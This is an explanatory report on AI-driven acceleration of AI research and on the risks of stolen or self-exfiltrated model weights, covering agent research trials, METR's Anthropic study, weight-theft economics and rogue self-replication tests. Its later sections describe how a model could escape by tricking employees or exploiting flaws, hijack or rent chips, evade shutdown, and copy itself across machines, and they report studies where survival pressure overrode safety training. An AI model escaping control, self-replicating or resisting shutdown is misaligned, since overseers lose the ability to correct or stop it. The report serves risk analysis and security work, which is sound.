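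Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for chips, and open web access. It could start helper agents and ask for AI reviews of its drafts. The experimenters fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no hints about the research.

Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had started with ideas much like the original authors', then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

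The agents also responded poorly to good criticism. Their AI reviewers, including a helper agent that saw only the finished paper, raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The helper agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with better data or a different method.

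Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. These biases could get a borderline paper rejected, but neither of these was close to borderline. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first setup is less likely to explain them. How far the result applies to later models is unknown. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models that it hasn't released.

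### METR's study inside Anthropic

An AI system that can't finish a project alone can still make the people using it much faster. To find out whether this was happening at Anthropic, METR researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

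In a calculation quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier figure, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, so outsiders who compare only public models would miss some of the acceleration.

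Other reasonable methods give different estimates. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, both of which would exaggerate the change.

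METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, then on that estimate Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding doesn't fully answer this objection, because it covers training compute and not the chips used for experiments.

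Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a sensible reason to withhold the evidence, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement. METR has some independence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models.

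### From faster tasks to faster progress

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had already criticised one of the company's earlier staff surveys for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and had pointed to METR's own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

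But even if every employee had answered accurately, the company could still be moving only twice as fast, because the steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as human review, limit the overall pace. If a researcher spends 60% of her time on things other than writing code, a 100-day project still takes 60 days when AI writes the code instantly.

Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude produced more code. OpenAI expects the same pattern, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown, so the increase can't all be credited to the agents.

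A very large increase in code is still informative. Thomas Kwa, in a personal analysis that others at METR dispute, tried to estimate from the growth in Anthropic's code output how much more productive its researchers had become. Suppose a team splits its time equally between coding and other work, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of the other work. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the team could at most double its code output, because the other work would fill the whole day. If output rises far more than that, either AI is speeding up the other work too, or much of the new code needs less thought and is probably less valuable. The number of lines alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

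Similarly, a model with better test scores speeds up overall progress only if it has improved at the step that is holding the research back.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a bigger shortfall than the rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's main arguments, which are that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research, that returns diminish, and that there was no sign yet of progress accelerating.

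METR's study is evidence against the last of these, at least for Anthropic, but it doesn't address the first. Naam revisited the subject in November with newer data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that the length of real task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted by METR's trend line or by the AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of rapid takeoff. He blames the selection of test tasks, because testers need tasks with a clear pass or fail and real work is messier.

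Naam is right that the difference matters for forecasts, since a trend on tidy tasks is weak evidence of when AI will manage untidy ones. His comparison over time is less reliable because the tasks change. OpenAI reports that its researchers now give agents longer and higher-level tasks than before. If the tasks get harder as the agents improve, success rates can stay flat while ability rises. Researchers may also avoid giving agents tasks they expect them to fail, which could make success rates overstate ability.

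METR and Naam also looked at different companies and measured different things. METR found a faster rate of improvement at Anthropic, while Naam relied mainly on OpenAI because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on real tasks. They can both be right, since an assistant that needs help every few hours could still double a company's pace. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions, but METR also saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that naively extrapolating from METR's study leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. That would require AI to take over the remaining human steps as quickly as it took over coding, which the study doesn't establish.

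### Strong, weak and unmeasured steps

OpenAI classifies its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents are strongest at building and running. In one project set by Kirgis and colleagues, four rented machines kept crashing until the agent traced the fault to a missing folder and fixed it. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who responded had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now attend the sessions where specialists help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

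The agents are uneven at research design and analysis. The original authors were impressed by their literature reviews and found their first hypotheses reasonable, but the experiments were too small to be conclusive. One agent caught a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its main finding. It also tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that type could work, an inference one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

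The agents communicated their work badly. Both papers broke the page limit, and the personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the human version had 15. The graders struggled to tell what the agents had done. This may matter more than it seems inside a company, because people have to understand a result before they can decide whether to build on it.

The evidence on how well models make research decisions is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were bad at judging when to abandon an approach. But gentic.news reports that in Anthropic's comparison of choices for the next step in a research session, its best model beat the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Picking the next step in a project already under way is a smaller decision than picking the project or giving up on it. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, which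 shows that researchers seldom delegate it but doesn't measure how well the agents would do it.

No public measurement shows how often an AI system's idea ends up in a company's main training run, or how well AI would divide scarce chips between competing projects over several months. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than steady work to raise well-defined scores. If it depends mostly on the steady work, the skills the agents lacked matter less for self-improvement than two rejected papers suggest.

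## Why research ability makes stolen or escaped weights more dangerous

In 2023, when AI systems could do very little research, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, considered which abilities would matter most if a model could copy its own weights to a server outside the company. His essay *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* lists research skill among those that add little or nothing to a model's chances of leaving but change how much harm it could do afterwards. A model would not need new ideas about training to escape. It could persuade or trick an employee into copying it, or exploit a security flaw in the developer's systems, and then it would only need to install and debug some existing software to run elsewhere.

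The argument for guarding research-capable models more closely therefore rests mainly on what happens after a copy is lost. Nobody can recall the copy. An ordinary lost model soon becomes outdated, which limits the damage. But a model that can do AI research could help its holder keep up with newer models, and the holder can keep working when the developer pauses for safety. Each of these steps has exceptions, most of which depend on whether the holder is a model acting alone, a criminal gang or a state with its own data centres.

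### No way to recall a copy

Leike counts a model as under its developer's control if the developer can take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. Once the model runs on someone else's servers, the developer has to ask their owner for help and may get no answer. Even a helpful owner can't delete backups stored elsewhere. In a study of how to protect model weights, RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

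However, model weights do nothing until someone runs them, and a very large model won't run on a laptop. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national access to advanced AI, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised chips for running its Kimi K3 model. Most people who want to use a model of that size have to go through a cloud provider, which can verify its customers and log their activity. So it may be possible to stop a stolen or escaped model from running even while its weights remain outside the developer's control.

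That is a serious obstacle for a gang or an escaped model that has to rent its chips, but it doesn't affect a state that owns a data centre. A thief without chips today can keep the weights and run them later.

### Why an ordinary lost model goes stale

Leike expected that an escaped model probably couldn't compete at building more capable models, so its abilities would become outdated and it would lose influence relative to newer systems.

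Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how fast this happens. Epoch AI put the average lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones at four months between January and May 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. If a thief had stolen the best closed model in January and not improved it, anyone could have downloaded a model about as good by May or June.

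An outdated model can still do harm. If it could find security flaws in January, it can find them just as well in June in any software that nobody has patched. Leike thought an escaped model might commit crimes to pay its cloud bills. But by June, criminals could download a similar model anyway, so a stolen one adds little to the harm they could do. For a model that can't do research, most of the extra harm from losing the weights comes in the first few months.

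### How research ability could extend the lead

Suppose a thief steals a model that is four months ahead of the best open-weight models, which keep improving at a steady pace. How long the lead lasts depends on how quickly the thief can improve the stolen model.

| Thief's pace, compared with open-weight models | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 4 months |
| Half as fast | 8 months |
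| Three-quarters as fast | 16 months |
| Equally fast | Indefinitely |

A modest amount of research ability can therefore make a theft matter for much longer. To stay ahead of everyone else, the thief only has to keep up with the models that anyone can download, not with the original developer. The thief can also use any methods that the developers of those downloadable models publish.

Stealing a more advanced model doesn't automatically give the thief a lead with its next model, because the thief still has to train that one with its own methods. The stolen model could help by writing training data for the next model or by working on the training methods. Research ability matters mainly for work on the methods.

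Anyone holding the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could then redistribute the unconstrained version at scale. This danger depends much less on research ability than the lost lead does, since any competent team can fine-tune a model. An escaped model with no human help would have to do its own fine-tuning, and Leike pointed out that it would then face unsolved alignment problems. It would have no reliable way to ensure that the retrained version shared its goals.

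Leike gave three reasons to doubt that an escaped model could stay at the frontier. It would need many chips and world-class skill in machine learning. If it had that skill, its original owner could use the same model for the same purpose, provided the owner could keep it aligned.

The evidence from 2026 mostly weakens the argument about skill. Although METR tentatively credited AI with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested couldn't carry out a whole research project. A model stolen in 2026 is thus good at research engineering but weak at leading research, which makes it more useful to a thief who employs good scientists than to an escaped copy working alone.

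The chip shortage is still a good reason to doubt that an escaped model could compete, but it was never a reason to dismiss theft by a state. Leike was writing about a model that escapes by itself and would have to find its own chips.

He is also still right that the original developer, with the same model and more chips, should improve faster than the thief. But the developer keeps its lead only while it continues its research, and that lead does not protect people the thief attacks in the meantime.

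### A holder who doesn't have to pause

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its newest model may want to stop and fix it before training the next one. Someone who has stolen the model faces much less pressure to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves wouldn't have the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that encourage companies to deploy models safely.

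Theft also shortens the time a developer can pause without falling behind. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. If a Chinese company improved its models at the same pace as an American one, the American company could pause for about six months without being overtaken. If the Chinese company stole the newest weights, any pause would put the American company behind. A company that plans to use its lead for safety work therefore has to keep that lead until it is ready to pause.

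A government that steals a model it can't control also endangers itself, so it might sign an agreement to limit AI development. But the stolen copy would make that agreement harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that monitoring how people use a finished model would require inspectors to watch every running copy. It proposes keeping the weights in a few known data centres, with security that can stop insiders and that the other side can check. If one copy has already left, inspectors can never be sure they have found them all.

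This problem is more serious for a model that can do research. A large training run is hard to hide because it takes so many chips, but the copies that design experiments and write the code could be spread over many smaller sites. The inspectors might then miss most of the work until the holder began to train a large successor.

### How many copies one file could run

How much research a thief can get from stolen weights depends partly on how many copies of the model the thief can run. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. That fits on a single hard drive, and a connection that carries a billion bits a second could transfer it in a little over two hours. People have carried many more drives than that across borders. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025, four Chinese engineers flew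 to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose this one uses 49 billion. Each active parameter takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes 98 billion. A copy that produces 50 tokens a second, roughly 37 words, needs 4.9 trillion operations a second. If the thief has 10,000 chips and each can do 4×10^14 useful operations a second, then:

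number of copies = (10,000 × 4×10^14) / (2 × 49×10^9 × 50) ≈ 816,000

About 800,000 copies is the upper limit, because the calculation covers only arithmetic. Running the model also requires holding it in memory and reading weights from memory for every token. Although the model uses only 49 billion parameters per token, different tokens use different ones, so the entire terabyte has to be available. No single chip of this kind can hold that much, so the thief has to connect many chips into a group that shares one set of weights.

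Every copy also needs its own memory for the text it is working on, such as code, experiment logs and notes. Suppose this takes 10 gigabytes per copy, and each chip has 140 gigabytes of memory and can read 4.8 terabytes a second. After storing the weights, a group of 64 chips has room for almost 800 copies. But for each copy to produce 50 tokens a second, the group must read the terabyte of weights and every copy's 10 gigabytes 50 times a second, which it can do for only about 510 copies. The thief has enough chips for 156 such groups, which can run around 80,000 copies in total, a tenth of the upper limit.

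The total depends heavily on how much text each copy has to keep in working memory. If each copy needed 1 gigabyte instead of 10, memory would hardly be a constraint and the total would return to about 800,000. But research involves long documents and sessions that last for hours, so the lower total, which assumes 10 gigabytes, is probably a better guide. A more efficient design could raise that total by reducing the working memory each copy needs.

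Running a few copies would be cheap. In 2024, RAND estimated that the computing cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, running one copy continuously would cost less than $22 a day. A newer model could cost quite a different amount, but a thief wouldn't need a national budget to run a few hundred copies.

Even 80,000 copies would far outnumber today's frontier AI researchers. They wouldn't do the work of 80,000 people, though, because they would tend to think alike and would take up chips that experiments need.

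### Thieves who have the chips

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each class to the security level that should stop it.

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers and attacks sprayed at random targets |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups with other priorities |
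| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that those states care about most |

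The study drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It describes a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible for states but beyond the three weaker classes of attacker. A company can therefore be well protected against criminals and still be open to attacks that its security staff have never had to consider.

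RAND concluded that SL5, the level of security needed against the strongest states, is "currently not possible." It thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it, and that some of the measures could take years. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers in question, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

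The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures could keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. The judgement is also two years old, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

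According to that report, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral cases that RAND cited are consistent with this if they count as leaks rather than thefts. The lack of confirmed thefts is some evidence that ordinary criminals haven't stolen weights, since they often try to sell what they steal. It is weaker evidence about states, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

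A state could put stolen weights to use. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but a country that far behind can still have many more than the 10,000 chips in the calculation above. Chinese companies bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and design graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. They also rent top-end chips in other countries, which American export rules allow. The four engineers with the suitcases had rented about 300 servers for a single project. If each server held eight chips, a common arrangement, they would have had 2,400 chips.

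Leike points out that if a developer tightens its security, only the more capable models can escape, so the average escape does more harm. Tighter security also leaves only the more capable thieves, who can do more harm with what they steal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang and a state each have a 2% chance this year of stealing a model that can do research, and that the state would do ten times as much harm with it because it has chips and scientists. Security that stops the gang but not the state would halve the expected number of thefts but reduce the expected harm by only 9%. Protecting such a model only against criminals therefore leaves most of the risk in place.

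### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known account of such a theft is AI 2027, a fictional scenario written in 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on AI systems able to speed up AI research. By 2027 those systems are making better versions of themselves while the human researchers watch. China has gathered its new chips in one enormous data centre, but its software is falling behind, so it steals OpenBrain's weights. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's writers, China then stays almost level with the United States, and an arms race follows.

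The scenario shows how research ability could change the motive for a theft. The rival has chips and scientists but lacks the software that would make them more productive. OpenBrain is also pulling ahead too fast for the rival to catch up by ordinary means, which makes a risky operation more attractive. The rival would expect an ordinary model to be outdated within months and would have to keep stealing new ones, but a single theft could be enough if the stolen model can do research.

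The scenario is doubtful as a forecast on at least one important point. It gives China's central site 10% of the world's AI computing power, about as much as a leading American company has. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has 16 times as much as China. If that's right, all of China has at most about 6% of the world's total, even if no other country has any. A thief with less computing power would gain less from the weights but would also have a stronger reason to steal them. The scenario isn't evidence that a theft will happen, and it assumes that the developer's security is poor.

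### Weights or algorithmic secrets?

A thief could take a developer's methods instead of its model. In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treats weights and algorithmic secrets as separate targets and warns that the leading companies protect neither properly.

Stolen weights can be used immediately on relatively few chips, but the model stays the same unless someone improves it. A stolen training method improves every model the thief trains from then on, but it is useless without the chips to train one. A gang would therefore get almost nothing from a method, while a state with large data centres and experienced researchers might prefer the methods to the weights.

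Another RAND report warns that theft of algorithmic insights could compress years of progress. If the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months, a figure Eth and Davidson also cite, then methods two years ahead of the thief's own could help as much as having eight times as many chips. This is an upper bound, because rivals publish or rediscover many of the same ideas.

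Methods are also much harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few secure servers, and the file is so large that it is difficult to copy unnoticed. The RAND report on insights points out that methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. For this reason, AI 2027's *Security Forecast* gives each company two ratings on RAND's scale, one for its weights and one for its secrets. A company could protect its weights at SL4 and still have several hundred employees who could each describe how it trained them.

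The known cases fit this pattern. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology for China. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that prosecutors accused him of taking more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of those chips. He allegedly uploaded the files to a personal account over the course of a year while secretly working for two companies in China. His job already gave him access, so he didn't need advanced hacking tools.

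OpenAI has had similar problems. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that, according to several people familiar with the company's practices, anyone with access to its main code repository could see details of many unrelated projects. The company replied that it keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under stricter controls. In 2023 an outsider got into its internal message channels and took details about GPT-4. In July 2026, researchers from a security firm used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI staff accounts and reached the main code repository. None of these intruders is known to have taken weights.

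AI agents make stolen documents more useful. OpenAI's main code store was so large and complicated that it may once have put off intruders, but an agent can search all of it. A thief with a capable research model could have it read the stolen code, work out which methods matter and rebuild them on different hardware, so weights and secrets are more useful together than separately.

Research ability makes a model's weights more valuable to steal, because the thief may be able to use the model to discover new methods instead of stealing them from the developer. Agents couldn't yet run original projects alone in the 2026 tests, so a state with plenty of chips may still gain more by stealing the developer's methods than the weights. The weights could become the more valuable of the two if models get better at choosing and designing experiments.

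### Does theft matter if similar models are free?

The short lag between open-weight and closed models complicates the case for strict protection of weights. If the best open-weight models are only four months behind, even perfect security would delay public access to a closed model's abilities by only about four months.

But four months may be an underestimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October 2026. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concluded that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. The post acknowledges that it may overstate the gap, since outside companies may run open-weight models badly and lower their scores. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, puts the gap on Epoch's index at three to seven months since the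 Chinese model R1 was released, but cautions that the index tests models in a simple setup without the coding programs they were trained to use.

None of these figures measures the lag in research ability. They also compare models that outsiders can test. METR found something newer inside Anthropic, and a thief inside a developer's network might do the same. A company's best internal research model could therefore be further ahead of the open-weight models than any published comparison suggests.

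Some of the free models' progress also comes from the closed ones. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In September 2026, American security agencies said that six Chinese companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as a way to capture a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

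80,000 Hours reports an estimate that China's shortage of computing power should leave it about 13 months behind, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap, which would help explain why the actual lag is about six and a half months. If so, rivals already get part of what a theft would give them. But distillation works only on a model that the rival can query. If a developer keeps a model for its own research, a rival can't send it millions of messages, and stealing the weights becomes one of the few ways to get its abilities.

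The value of a four-to-eight-month delay depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress is steady, the delay gives defenders a little time to patch software and prepare. If research models have started to speed up their own development, models a few months apart could differ greatly in ability, and a developer might need all of that time to test its next model. The open-weight objection is therefore weaker against securing these models than against securing ordinary ones. It would become decisive if an open-weight model could also speed up its own development, because there would be little left to protect.

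### Could secrecy make a race worse?

Theft can intensify a race between countries, as it does in AI 2027. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage and worsen the competition. A developer that suddenly loses its lead has less time for safety work and more reason to rush.

Secrecy can also intensify a race, because a government that can't tell how far ahead its rival is may assume the worst and speed up. If a company hides everything about its models, outside scientists can't check its safety claims or help fix problems they don't know about. Strict limits on access inside a company could slow everyone down, including the people who study a model's dangers.

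Most of these drawbacks come from hiding information, so the objection to secrecy is much stronger for algorithmic methods than for weights. A developer can lock up the weights and still tell the public what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and what went wrong. Protecting algorithmic secrets makes openness harder, because an honest account of why progress has sped up may give them away. Anthropic redacted METR's study for this reason.

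## What an escaped model would need in order to improve itself

A model that escaped without a human sponsor would start with only its own weights, whereas a state that stole them would already have chips, scientists and money. The model would have to find machines to run on, pay for them or take them over, and keep them when someone tried to shut it down. It could use only the remaining computing power for research.

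In November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR used the rogue replication threat model to describe how an escaped model could survive. In a later evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR defined rogue replication as an AI system's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of people, and to evade shutdown. It treated the automation of AI research as a separate threat, defined as AI making researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion. An escaped model would need both abilities to improve itself, but most tests of how such a model would fare cover only replication.

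### Paying for somewhere to run

Two of Nvidia's H100 chips are enough to run Qwen3.5-122B, a mid-sized open-weight model from China. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $44,000 to $70,000 a year. At the same price per chip, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for its much larger Kimi K3 would cost $1.4 million to $2.2 million a year. A group of that size can run hundreds of copies at once, so each copy is cheap, but an escaped model would need access to all 64 chips before it could start running and earn any money.

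After that, the number of copies could grow only if the average copy earned more than its computing cost. Honest work would be a poor source of income, because the original developer sells the same model and doesn't have to hide its identity. Crime might pay better, as Leike expected, but it would give banks and police a reason to investigate.

Hijacked servers would cost nothing, but Air and colleagues note that only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. They think finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the laboratory.

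Renting chips has a different drawback, because the owner of a rented machine can often copy what is on it. An escaped model could therefore end up competing with copies of itself run by other people. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, an independent writer's fictional spin-off from *AI 2027*, a cloud company notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run enormous workloads. Someone there works out that the customer is a frontier AI, copies its weights and sells access to them.

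### Surviving shutdown

A cloud company can close an escaped model's account once it recognises the customer, and the owner of a hijacked server can wipe it. But if copies of the model are running in many places, someone has to find and disable every one.

In November 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to manage rogue replication within the next six months. It aggressively extrapolated the growth in their time horizons and got a worst-case estimate of 13 hours and 25 minutes for April 2026, and it considered anything below 20 hours too little for a catastrophe of this kind. METR also argued that agents do worse in messy real conditions than in tests. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. An escaped model would also have fraud investigators and police working against it.

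The six months ended in the spring of 2026. By then, METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from a different company, at 16 hours or more. METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were too uncertain to rule out a much longer horizon. The time-horizon part of the argument therefore no longer offers much reassurance, but the part about hostile conditions is still plausible. The breakouts of 2026 showed that agents can sometimes beat real defences, but not that they can do so for months while also funding themselves.

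The Rogue Replication Timeline assumes that they can. In its scenario, rogue AIs start spreading in mid-2026, after someone releases the weights of a capable enough model, and about 100,000 copies are running by November. About 70% of them only earn money. In reality, Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in October 2026.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that measure the skills a model would need to spread copies of itself. The tests cover four areas: obtaining computing power and money, obtaining weights, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it there. One test requires the model to pass the identity checks that banks use, and another requires it to buy time on a cloud service.

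AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running.

To spread, a model with a 60% success rate on separate tests would have to get through all the stages in order and without detection. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each failure might alert someone. The tests are also simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

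Air and colleagues report that in the original RepliBench study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass rate above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. That pass rate counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of being credited with solving the task.

In a May 2026 study published with the research group Palisade, Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence at once. They placed an agent on one machine and a web application with a security flaw on another. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get login details, copy a model's weights and agent program to the second machine, and start a working copy there. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

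| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successful attempts, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |

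Some models refused often. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 attempts, so it succeeded in only 7% of all runs. Leaving out refusals is the right way to measure ability, since a model trying to spread presumably wouldn't refuse.

A new copy could also repeat the process. In one run, the experimenters gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to one in the United States, and the chain continued to Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes and without further human help. Air and colleagues point out that companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion.

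The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one easy flaw and no defences such as a firewall or an intrusion alarm, and each stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The agents knew which machine to attack, and that machine already had the right chips. So the study shows that a model can install itself on a vulnerable machine with suitable chips, but it doesn't show how often a model would find one.

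The results for Claude and GPT are also weak evidence about whether those models could copy themselves. Outsiders can't access their weights, so the agents copied Qwen3.5-122B's instead. Those weights take up about 119 gigabytes and run on two chips. A frontier model's weights may be many times larger, and its developer's security protects them.

In all of these tests, the experimenters told the agent to replicate. Other tests omit that instruction to see whether a model will replicate unprompted. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an agent manages an online service on a cluster of machines, and the experimenters watch what it does when traffic is heavy or resources run short. The 2026 edition adds a program that regularly shuts down parts of the service, so the agent works under a constant threat of termination. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which also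 uses realistic settings, found that models with identical success rates at replication could pose very different risks, and that survival pressure may override a model's safety training. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models in that study tried to replicate under pressure.

However, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. The two findings may be compatible, because starting extra copies is a normal way to handle heavy traffic. An agent that already controls a cluster can start too many without trying to operate independently.

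A model's copies are no better at research than the original. In the growth model, replication adds to research effort but doesn't improve the software. To become more capable, an escaped model would have to use its copies for AI research, on whatever chips it could spare.

### How slow an outsider's research would be

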